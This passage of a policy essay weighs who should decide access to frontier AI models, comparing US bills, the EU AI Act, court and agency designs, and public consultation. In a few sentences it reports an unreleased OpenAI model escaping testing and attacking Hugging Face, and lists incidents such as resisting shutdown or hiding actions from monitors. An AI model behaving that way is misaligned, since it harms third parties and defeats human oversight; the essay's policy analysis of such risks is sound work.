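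Company decisions often lack such checks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a paper published in April 2026, points out that no outside body could demand a justification or impose consequences when Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, in ways that some observers thought weakened it. The paper also held that no institution could compel a frontier developer to delay or withdraw a model, but the Commerce Department compelled one to do so two months later. California's SB 53, which the paper discusses, requires developers to report incidents but gives no power over releases.

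Companies correct some mistakes without an election, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Customers can complain about a model's answers, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, and so cannot complain to its developer. Elections are also a limited check, because a voter cannot remove a president over one AI decision and keep the rest of the government's programme.

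Accountability also works best when a decision can be reversed. Restrictions on access can be lifted, but model weights can't be withdrawn once they are published. The accountability argument is therefore a better reason to review restrictions regularly than to worry less about irreversible releases.

### Knowledge and speed

Most voters and legislators do not have the technical knowledge to judge a frontier model. If people without the relevant knowledge tend to decide badly, democratic control will lead to worse access decisions. The philosopher Jason Brennan makes a similar, more general argument for epistocracy, or rule by the well-informed. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post about his work, presents his answer to Estlund, which is that incompetent people should not hold power over others. This avoids the expert/boss fallacy because Brennan does not claim that knowledge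 entitles anyone to rule. *Estlund on Epistocracy* also concludes that Estlund's argument fails to rule out every form of epistocracy, though it gives other reasons to doubt that greater expertise warrants greater authority.

Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that societies need not choose between democracy and epistocracy, because a well-functioning representative democracy can itself produce informed rule. It does not need an official list of wise people, which others could reasonably dispute. In the case of AI, voters would need to judge only whether their representatives have handled the subject well, and the representatives could hire specialists. The argument assumes that the democracy functions well, but a legislature with few technical staff may rely on whichever company briefs it.

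People who defer to experts must also know which experts to obey. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority is justified when obeying the expert makes up for a person's own unreliability, unless the person faces much the same problem in following the expert. A legislator who could not assess the Fable bypass would also have struggled to choose between the government and the security specialists who disagreed with it. Independent tests and a record of past predictions would help if the legislator could see them.

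An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that no lawmaker thirty years ago foresaw what the internet would do for online shops and small businesses. This is a fair reason to be wary of confident bans, but companies and scientists are also bad at predicting how a technology will be used. The difficulty of prediction supports making rules easy to revise, whoever makes them.

Legislatures are also slow. New frontier models came out every few months in 2026, while a US statute can take years to pass, so a law written for one model may take effect after its successor is released. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, pointed out that members of the new Congress wanted strict AI rules, but any bill would also have to survive a veto from an administration that preferred light regulation.

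Legislators can avoid part of this problem by setting a procedure once and letting a specialised body apply it to each model. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, under clear requirements and limits. The Federation of American Scientists sees advantages in US state legislatures, which have shorter cycles, can run pilot programmes and can pass laws that expire unless renewed. State laws are less suited to a national security emergency, when officials may have only hours to act.

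Acting quickly can also produce bad decisions. Officials issued the Fable order within about a day of hearing about the bypass, and later withdrew it. Emergency powers can be useful, but someone needs to check soon after they are used whether the emergency was real.

### Majorities, capture and developers' rights

A majority may ban models that a minority, such as dissidents, badly needs. In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues that dissidents cannot safely plan a protest with a model on a company's servers, because the company can read their requests and governments can demand the records. Many people also lack the bank card that such services require. A downloaded model avoids both problems, but voters in a safe country could ban open-weight models without suffering the consequences.

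Gladstein, who trains activists to use AI, concedes that models small enough for a phone cannot yet run the assistants they need. The minority still has a real interest, which constitutions can protect by giving people rights that a majority cannot vote away. Under Christiano's principle of public equality, a majority also acts wrongly if it treats some people's basic interests as less important than its own.

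A majority could also accept a catastrophic risk because the benefits are immediate and the harm is unlikely or distant. Constitutional rights offer less protection against this, because many of the possible victims may not know they are at risk or may not have been born. A legislature can partly guard against its own short-sightedness by setting risk thresholds before a popular product arrives. The alternatives to democratic control may be worse, since a company racing its rivals has more to gain from an early release than an ordinary voter does.

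Another objection is that regulated companies will end up controlling the regulator, which economists call regulatory capture. Large developers have money, lobbyists and technical knowledge that officials lack, and they gain from rules that keep competitors out. Howard (2023) observed in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that many people who wrote an influential proposal for regulating frontier models had links to OpenAI, Google or organisations funded by their investors. A licensing system would make newcomers ask permission to compete, and he thought it would give enormous power to an undemocratic licensing board.

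In July 2026, employees of frontier developers organised *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter with more than 1,300 signatures that asked the US government to support an international slowdown. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* warned that such a system could make a few companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. Companies also use their influence to prevent regulation. Persuasion's *We Need An AI Regulator* notes that the investor Marc Andreessen created an organisation that spent heavily on lobbying against it.

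The risk that companies will capture a regulator is a reason to build it carefully rather than to do without one, because without regulation the same companies make access decisions on their own. A regulator is especially vulnerable when it relies on companies for information. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing test results if these can trigger enforcement, and recommends that the threshold for a review not depend on what companies volunteer.

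Developers may object that a model is their own work, and that the state needs a strong reason to interfere with people's general freedom to publish or withhold what they make. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that a US licensing scheme could face challenges under free-speech and administrative law, but it also lists working precedents for approval before use, including those for aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. Owners of dangerous things have long faced limits on what they may do with them. The right to withhold a model is stronger than the right to release it, because a release can put others at risk.

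### Gatekeeping and concentrated power

Howard, who founded the AI research group fast.ai, objects more broadly to controlling access to models. He argues that no one can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never cause harm, so regulators who want guaranteed safety must give the public only a limited service instead of the full model. Anyone with the full model then has a large advantage, so rivals and criminals will try to train their own or steal a copy, until only the rich and the unscrupulous have the most powerful technology. Howard fears these groups could become more powerful than any state. He would instead regulate risky uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and strengthen that infrastructure against attack.

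The argument is right that trusted-access programmes have a drawback. Glasswing gave its partners an advantage over everyone else, including foreign governments. But a safeguard can be worthwhile without guaranteeing safety. A restriction that delays most attackers for six months gives software companies time to repair flaws.

Howard also assumed that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Events in 2026 make that hard to accept without qualification. In *Locked Down*, Leicht cites an unreleased OpenAI model that broke out of testing and attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. Testing is a kind of use, but rules that apply only to products for customers would not have covered this incident.

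Open release does not necessarily spread power evenly. Truthout points out that large companies and agencies have the data centres, private data and specialist staff needed to get the most from a downloaded model. Howard argues mainly against restriction, not against letting the public decide. He calls for broad consultation, and voters who found him convincing could choose openness. Leicht thinks governments will take more control of AI whatever anyone argues, and recommends security measures that distribute some power instead of concentrating all of it.

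### An elected president and a democratic process

Defenders of the Fable order could argue that it was already an example of democratic control, since voters had elected the president, his appointee signed the order, and Congress had passed the export-control law behind it. That is a better claim to authority than any company has. But winning an election entitles a president to hold an office with legal limits, and does not make every later decision democratic. Citizens also need to know which rules officials are following and why, and be able to challenge them.

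The day after the order, Frazier (2026) tested it against four principles in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. He was writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation.

| Principle | What it requires | Frazier's criticism of the Fable order |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | People know the rules that govern them | The public learned of the order from Anthropic, not the government |
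| Prospectivity | People can adjust their conduct before the government enforces a rule | Developers had little reason to expect export controls on a released model |
| Legality | Officials act only where they have clear authority | Legal scholars doubted that export rules for fixed information sent to known recipients could cover a model that answers anonymous users |
| Generality | Officials treat like cases alike | Other developers had models with advanced hacking abilities but received no such order |

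The criticism about publicity is the strongest, and later events did little to answer it. The criticism about legality is less certain. The Atlantic Council notes that the Commerce Department has controlled exports of encryption software for decades, so its authority can extend to software. The think tank does object that export controls normally target particular uses, such as building a weapon, while this order covered every foreign user of a whole model. On generality, the government did ask OpenAI less than two weeks later to limit GPT-5.6, but that was a private request rather than a legal order, so it hardly treated the two companies equally.

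Lazar illustrates why publicity matters with the example of a town that lets a computer secretly choose 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish, nobody can tell whether the order has any authority. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority. Companies left out of the GPT-5.6 preview were in a similar position because they were unsure who had excluded them.

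The White House tried to create a more regular process through its executive order of 2 June, which called for a framework by 1 August under which companies could voluntarily submit models for pre-release review. The administration had not published the framework by 13 October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that even the models it covered were unclear. In *Cato’s Londoño*, a Cato Institute press statement, policy analyst Juan Londoño asked how people would know that models were safe if the results stayed secret. Security may justify withholding details that would help an attacker, but it is much harder to see why it would justify withholding the procedure.

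Unclear rules also give officials leverage. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration could begin by demanding safeguards against cyberweapons and later demand that a model agree with federal policy. This is a prediction, but the government had already punished Anthropic in March for refusing to allow certain military uses. In *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, Raul (2026), who had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, called the punishment a violation of the company's rights to free speech and due process. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) likewise argued that the government's power to sanction AI companies had few clear limits and threatened protected expression.

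Critics on the left and right agree that Congress should legislate, though they disagree about how strict the law should be. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, from the conservative think tank AEI, gives a practical reason for legislating: without a shared understanding of risk, officials cannot tell a new danger from an old flaw that turns up in a more powerful model.

### The public sets the standard and experts apply it

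Many of these arguments point to a division of labour in which citizens and their representatives decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists test whether a model exceeds that level. Christiano has developed a general version for the modern state, in which citizens choose society's aims while officials and experts work out the means. The Atlantic Council proposes a similar division for AI. Congress would set the standard of evidence for emergency action, and the Commerce Department could enforce a restriction only after its technical specialists had made a written finding.

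This arrangement addresses several objections. Voters do not have to understand software flaws, a legislature does not have to act on every release, and experts do not have to decide what society should value. However, it assumes that experts can apply a standard without making important value judgements.

Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that poses an unacceptable risk of a serious cyberattack. Testers would have to decide which kinds of attacker to consider, how long to let them try and whether to leave the model's filters on. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below its Critical threshold partly because the model had not built a complete attack on its own. Someone more worried about skilled criminals, who need help with only one difficult step, might have chosen a different threshold.

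Setting the pass mark for a test is also a value judgement. A strict version of a test might stop 95 out of 100 dangerous models and wrongly stop 20 out of 100 safe ones, while a lenient version might stop 80 dangerous models and 5 safe ones. If one model in 20 is dangerous, the strict version is better only when releasing a dangerous model is more than 19 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Experts can estimate how many models are dangerous, but they have no special authority to say how many useful products society should give up to stop one of them.

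Legislators can reduce this discretion by saying which mistakes they consider worse and by how much. But detailed instructions take longer to write and update, and they require technical advice, which brings back the problems of speed and competence. Lazar points out that designing computer systems involves many small value judgements that people miss when they look only at the result. He wants these judgements on the public record so that people can object to them.

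Testers could also report whether different reasonable assumptions would have changed the verdict. If a model fails under every plausible assumption about attackers and filters, the testers' own values made little difference, and they can safely apply the rule. If the verdict depends on the assumptions, an accountable official should choose among them and explain the choice. Even under a very detailed law, testers would keep some discretion because they would still have to decide which assumptions are plausible enough to test.

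## Who should have the power to block a release

Even if elected representatives decide how much risk is acceptable and specialists test models against that standard, somebody still needs the power to block a release. That could be the developer's own management, a technical agency, a security or trade department, a court, or a regulator that covers several countries. These bodies differ in what they know, how fast they can act and which mistakes they tend to make. Four US proposals from 2026 would divide the power in different ways, while the EU has already given it to the European Commission.

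### The developer

In the United States, the developer normally decides first whether to release a model, and the most detailed bill in Congress would preserve that arrangement. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. It would require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they use test results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. Developers would not need officials to approve the decision.

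A developer acts when its own tests show that a model has crossed a threshold the developer set. It can also restrict access fastest, by shelving a launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, or by switching off a hosted model the same day.

Developers are most likely to err by releasing too early, and they can also change their own thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that made a major change to its framework would have to publish a justification within 30 days, but would not need anyone's permission. A framework also does not guarantee that outsiders will see the developer apply it. *Beyond the Binary* noted in 2025 that Meta had published the weights of its most advanced models without publicly assessing those models against its own safety framework.

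For the very largest developers, the FRONTIER Act adds a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor judges whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. That is partly a value judgement, and the bill leaves it to a private organisation. An unfavourable report does not stop a release, but the auditor can recommend corrections, and must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

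### A technical agency

A technical agency employs people who can test a model themselves. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, already examines frontier models under agreements with developers, but the Atlantic Council points out that CAISI has no authority to restrict those models.

An earlier Senate bill would make testing compulsory. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Energy Department would run an evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Nobody could deploy such a model without following the programme's rules for taking part, and publishing the weights would count as deployment. Testing would depend on the amount of computation, so officials would not need evidence of danger before it began. A law of this kind also has to settle what happens to a model that takes part but does badly.

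An agency that must approve every frontier model will typically err by taking too long. The public will blame officials for a disaster that follows an approval, but will rarely notice the benefits lost while a safe model waits. If each review takes ten weeks and a developer finishes a new model every three months, the next model is almost ready by the time customers can use the previous one. An agency without enough staff may make the opposite mistake and approve models it has no time to test. The Atlantic Council describes CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director.

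### Expert advice and the H5N1 papers

Experts can also advise on withholding something without having the power to decide. In 2011, research teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made forms of the bird flu virus H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread among people. The US government relied on advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December, the board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the main findings without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

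The journals had no legal duty to follow the advice, but both held the papers back while the discussion continued. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers also paused their experiments. The harder problem was keeping the details from the public while giving them to the scientists and health officials who needed them. In February a World Health Organization meeting concluded that nobody could set up a system for this quickly enough.

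At the end of March the board examined revised papers and new data, and reversed its advice. Its members supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government had meanwhile used a stronger power, insisting that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad. He applied under protest and received one.

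Advice alone therefore allowed several months for discussion, because the journals and researchers were willing to wait, which a company racing a competitor might not be. The board's members heard the same evidence and still split their vote, which suggests that putting experts in charge would not remove disagreement. Selective sharing is easier for AI, because a trusted-access programme can give chosen users access to a hosted model, whereas the board had no practical way to share the papers' details with only some people.

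### A security or trade department

A government department can act within hours, as the Commerce Department did against Fable 5. It can use intelligence that outside testers lack, and it can enforce an order with lawyers and penalties. But the minister in charge may act on evidence that nobody outside government can check, or may belong to an administration that has other disputes with the company. The typical failure is an overly broad order based on a danger that officials have not shown to exist.

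The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. California law uses the same figures in its definition, reproduced by Counsel Stack.

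The harm must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending". Read literally, this requires only the risk to be close, not the disaster, so a model that might help someone build a weapon next year could qualify on the day of its release.

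The Secretary could issue a first order lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement made before any technical assessment. A longer order would need a written finding, and the developer could ask for a hearing and eventually go to court. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

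That rule might not prevent another order like the one in June. Lutnick reportedly cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would use Anthropic's models. Officials who gave the same reason could argue that they were not acting on catastrophic risk, and so could still use export controls.

Another bill introduced on the same day, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. Companies would have to be able to shut down their most expensive models, and the department could order a shutdown or a milder step once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the sponsor, Ted Lieu, and co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill shortly after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and attacked Hugging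 Face.

Covered incidents include unintended model conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include conduct that causes no measurable harm, such as interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal the developer did not intend. The response must be proportionate to the incident.

One House bill would let the Commerce Secretary act before any harm occurred, but only against a very large risk. The other would let Homeland Security act on a small loss of control, but only after it had happened, so the department could not block a first release because of what tests predicted. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, criticises the limit on the Commerce Secretary's power. The bill would require developers to report several kinds of incident that involve no harm,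 such as a loss of control, but the government could intervene only if it also found an imminent catastrophic risk.

Even the Hugging Face attack might not have counted under the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's model was undergoing an internal evaluation. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the exclusion ended when the model got out of that environment. The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It might not cover a company that only published weights.

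### A court

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would leave the final decision to a judge. The company had been showing it to members of Congress when Politico reported on it on 16 October. The Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. No other department, agency or official could suspend one.

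The trigger is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The figures match those in the FRONTIER Act, but the list of causes is shorter. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A model that helped someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon would apparently not qualify unless a listed cause was also involved. Independent evaluators, whom developers could pay, would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department.

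Requiring a judge's approval makes it harder for a minister to punish a company for unrelated reasons, because the government has to present evidence to someone who does not work for it before the restriction takes effect. In an emergency, federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours.

A judge may struggle to assess the risk, however. The reported test depends on whether a risk is imminent, and experts' estimates of how likely an attack is may differ by a factor of ten. A judge without technical staff could defer to the government, and then the hearing adds little protection. A judge who expects the kind of proof available in an ordinary dispute might refuse every request, because nobody can show in advance that a rare disaster will happen. Courts that don't simply defer to officials therefore typically err by blocking too little or too late.

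Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design because it lost two models to a departmental order in June. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, who called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done. He also thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That seems right about the power to block, since under the proposal Commerce would need a judge's agreement and could cite fewer dangers.

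In September, the Senate's Republican majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a bill with fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would reportedly use a court differently. They had published no text, but aides described the terms to Reuters. As Stan (2026) relays in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, developers would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and a company could then challenge the decision in federal court. The company would have to bring the case, and its model might stay blocked in the meantime.

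### A supranational regulator

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose AI models in all member states. A developer can avoid a national regulator by moving to a neighbouring country with looser rules, but avoiding the EU's rules means giving up a market of about 450 million people. The Act does not require a licence before release, but the Commission supervises models that developers offer in the EU. The Act imposes the strictest duties on models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

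Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to check compliance. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and it may demand access to the model, including its source code.

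Under Article 93, the Commission may then ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. As worded, the article requires only that a request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model be "necessary and appropriate". This is a vaguer condition for a harsher measure, although general principles of EU law would still require the measure to be proportionate.

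A developer that ignores a request from the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer and make any promises the developer offers legally binding. Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in EU product law, which normally include at least ten working days to respond before a decision, though the Commission can skip this step in an emergency.

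An ordinary case would probably take weeks or months, since it includes an evaluation, a dialogue and a comment period. Delay is a typical weakness of this design, as is pressure from member states that want to protect their own developers. The delay matters most for open-weight models, because a recall order cannot retrieve copies that have already been downloaded.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers, so the Commission has had little time to use them. The Commission imposed none of the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models between April and September.

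### Separating the assessor from the enforcer

A department that both judges a model's danger and orders restrictions on it can shape the evidence to fit a decision it has already made. The Atlantic Council proposes separating the two tasks. CAISI would review models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, could restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the government's civilian cyber-defence body, would supply information about threats. Emergency orders would go to Congress quickly and expire after a month unless officials had new evidence.

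Under the executive order of 2 June, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the voluntary review framework covers. The Atlantic Council prefers the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) because it is a standards body working under public agreements, so outsiders can see more of what it does.

Separating the power to assess risk from the power to restrict access might have changed the outcome in June. According to Anthropic, CAISI considered even Fable 5's original safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the export-control office might not have obtained the finding it needed.

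Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but could overrule that official. Technical assessments would inform the final decision but not bind it. This would keep one elected administration clearly responsible and avoid a deadlock in which testers hesitate while a danger grows, but it would also leave the Secretary free to ignore the specialists.

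Even the Atlantic Council's split is incomplete, because CAISI and the export-control office both answer to the Commerce Secretary. In Europe, the AI Office and the officials who would restrict a model also belong to one institution. A Secretary who wanted a particular finding could replace CAISI's director or cut its budget. A fixed term for the director and a rule that findings go to Congress unedited would make such pressure harder to apply.

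The proposal is also limited because it responds to the withdrawal of a product already in wide use. It would require the government to show "broad, ongoing harm" before an emergency suspension. That is a sensible standard for taking a service away from millions of customers, but if it were applied to a model that has not been released, the government could never act in time to prevent the harm.

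### The proposals by December 2026

The table compares the US proposals with the EU's existing law.

| | Who decides | What triggers a restriction | Evidence required | Can it stop a first release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Preliminary judgement for 45 days; then a written finding | Yes |
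| Senate draft, as reported by Stan | The federal government; agency and extent of power undecided | A model that the government judges unsafe | Undecided; negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | An incident such as loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A determination that the incident has occurred | No |
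| Anthropic's draft, as reported by CNA | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk with the same figures as the FRONTIER Act, from fewer causes | Enough to persuade the judge | Yes |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A restriction is "necessary and appropriate" | Usually an evaluation by the AI Office | Possibly, but the powers mainly suit models already on the market |

None of the four US proposals had become law by the start of December. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined bill might be ready for a floor vote in December. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte.

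The Senate talks had stopped even earlier. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar expected no committee action before the November election. Cruz said that he was frustrated and that the two parties had not yet agreed on a bill.

Democrats then won both chambers of Congress and will take control in January. Unpassed bills lapse when the old Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The bills' prospects are better than that suggests. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Cruz hoped both parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress.

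A main dispute is whether states may also block releases. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new duties on developers in several areas, and it appears to rule out state laws that require outside approval before release. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that when Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier draft with a broader ban, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that it would turn the existing minimum into a maximum. Trahan's rewrite would reportedly override only state laws weaker than the federal one. A developer could then face regulators in as many as fifty states, but states could still act if a federal administration was unwilling to.

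### One model under three designs

Suppose a company plans to publish a new model's weights on Friday. On Monday, its auditor finds that the model helped testers with ordinary programming skills take over a simulated water-treatment plant in 3 out of 10 attempts, which no public model had done. The auditor estimates a 5% chance that someone will use the model within a year to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The company puts the chance at 0.5% and refuses to delay the release.

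Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor who considered the risk imminent would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary by Thursday. The Secretary could block publication that evening, before government specialists had tested anything. The specialists would then have up to 45 days to repeat the auditor's work. The block would have delayed a useful model by several weeks if the company turned out to be right, but the government could no longer keep the weights private once they were published.

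Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would receive the same warning but would have to persuade a judge by Friday. The judge would have two expert estimates that differ by a factor of ten. She might order a short delay so that both sides could bring more evidence, or she might decide that a 5% chance over a year is not imminent. If she refused to block the release, anyone could download the weights that afternoon, and a successful appeal the following week would come too late.

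Now suppose the export-control office may act only on a written finding from CAISI, and the law extends this rule to unreleased models. CAISI needs two weeks to repeat the test. Its assessment may well be the best of the three, but by then thousands of people could have copies of the model.

The ranking changes if the company plans to run the model on its own servers. CAISI could finish its work after the launch, and the export-control office could restrict the model if the finding was bad. The public would face two weeks of added risk, but nobody would lose a harmless product because of a test that only one auditor ran. The Secretary's overnight order would look hasty in that case.

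A law could therefore impose a short hold on the publication of weights while an independent assessor works, but require the assessor's finding before any restriction on a model the developer can still withdraw. The FRONTIER Act does not make this distinction automatically, but it would let the Secretary restrict particular ways of providing a model. In the water-plant case, the Secretary could bar the company from publishing the weights but still let it offer the model from its own servers, with safeguards against attacks on industrial equipment.

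## How the public can take part

Members of the public can influence access decisions by voting for the legislators who set risk thresholds, commenting on draft rules, giving evidence at hearings, serving on citizens' assemblies and answering surveys. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot to resemble the population. Its members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Most of these methods take weeks or months, so they are better suited to setting a standing rule for all models than to making an urgent decision about one.

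### Standing rules and urgent cases

Legislation gives the public the most power, since a statute binds both companies and officials. A legislature could decide that a 1% yearly chance of an attack killing more than 50 people is too high, and leave specialists to estimate that chance for each model. The FRONTIER Act sets no numerical threshold for how likely the harm must be, so officials would have to decide.

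Agencies usually fill in the details of a law through notice-and-comment rulemaking. In the United States, an agency publishes a draft rule, accepts written comments, often for 30 or 60 days, and responds to the significant ones when it issues the final rule. A court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a serious objection, so one well-argued comment can matter more than thousands of identical ones.

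An agency can skip the public comment period in an emergency, and US export-control law exempts most Commerce Department decisions from it anyway. Commerce Secretary Lutnick therefore didn't have to consult the public before his June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which took effect immediately (Internet Governance Project, 2026). A 30-day comment period that began with the order would have ended 12 days after he withdrew it.

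Legislative hearings are faster to arrange. A committee can question officials and executives in public and hear from people who would bear the risk, such as hospital managers. It usually can't impose or lift a restriction, but it can find out how someone else made the decision. At a House hearing, an under secretary admitted that other agencies had not formally reviewed the Fable order.

A citizens' assembly needs time to recruit members, brief them and let them deliberate. It is most useful for questions of value that arise with every model, such as how many harmless requests a filter may block in return for better security, or whether hospitals should get a model before banks do. Officials could then apply the assembly's priorities in an emergency. An assembly could also review a restriction some months after it takes effect.

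Surveys are quick enough for an urgent case, but respondents may know too little about it. The polling company Verasight surveyed Americans on 18 and 19 June, while the Fable order was in force. When asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine if the model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion (*June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026).

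### The 2024 consultation on open weights

The US government has already asked for public comments on restricting access to models. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring the Commerce Department to consult the public on open-weight models and report on their risks and benefits. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises the president on technology policy, opened the consultation in February 2024 and gave people about a month to respond.

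The consultation received 332 comments from companies, academics, advocacy groups and individuals. Respondents included Meta, which published the weights of its main models, and OpenAI, which at the time kept its leading models closed. The comments are useful for the evidence and arguments they contain, but the balance of views among them does not measure public opinion, because people choose whether to respond and organisations with paid policy staff find it much easier to do so.

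In its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA cited public comments from both sides of the debate over open models. It judged these models by their marginal risk, as several commenters had recommended. NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence on the risks and be ready to act.

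The comments were not binding. NTIA had asked for information without proposing a rule, so it had no legal duty to answer each serious objection, and the president could ignore its advice. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025. Commenters would have had a stronger position in a formal rulemaking, because the agency would have had to defend its answers.

### Surveys on testing and blocking models

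Large majorities of Americans favour government testing of AI before release, but the size of the majority depends on the question. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, just before the Fable order. The institute recruited them from online panels that people choose to join and gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the full wording of the questions. Verasight surveyed 1,690 people a week later, with a margin of error of 2.8 points.

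An older survey gave people more information before asking for their views. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports the answers of 1,202 adults surveyed between 30 July and 7 August 2025. They read a briefing and five arguments for and five against testing AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. A program that failed the tests would not get approval for general use.

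| Survey | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | "Do you support or oppose government safety testing on AI models?" (after an argument from each side) | 59% support, 23% oppose |
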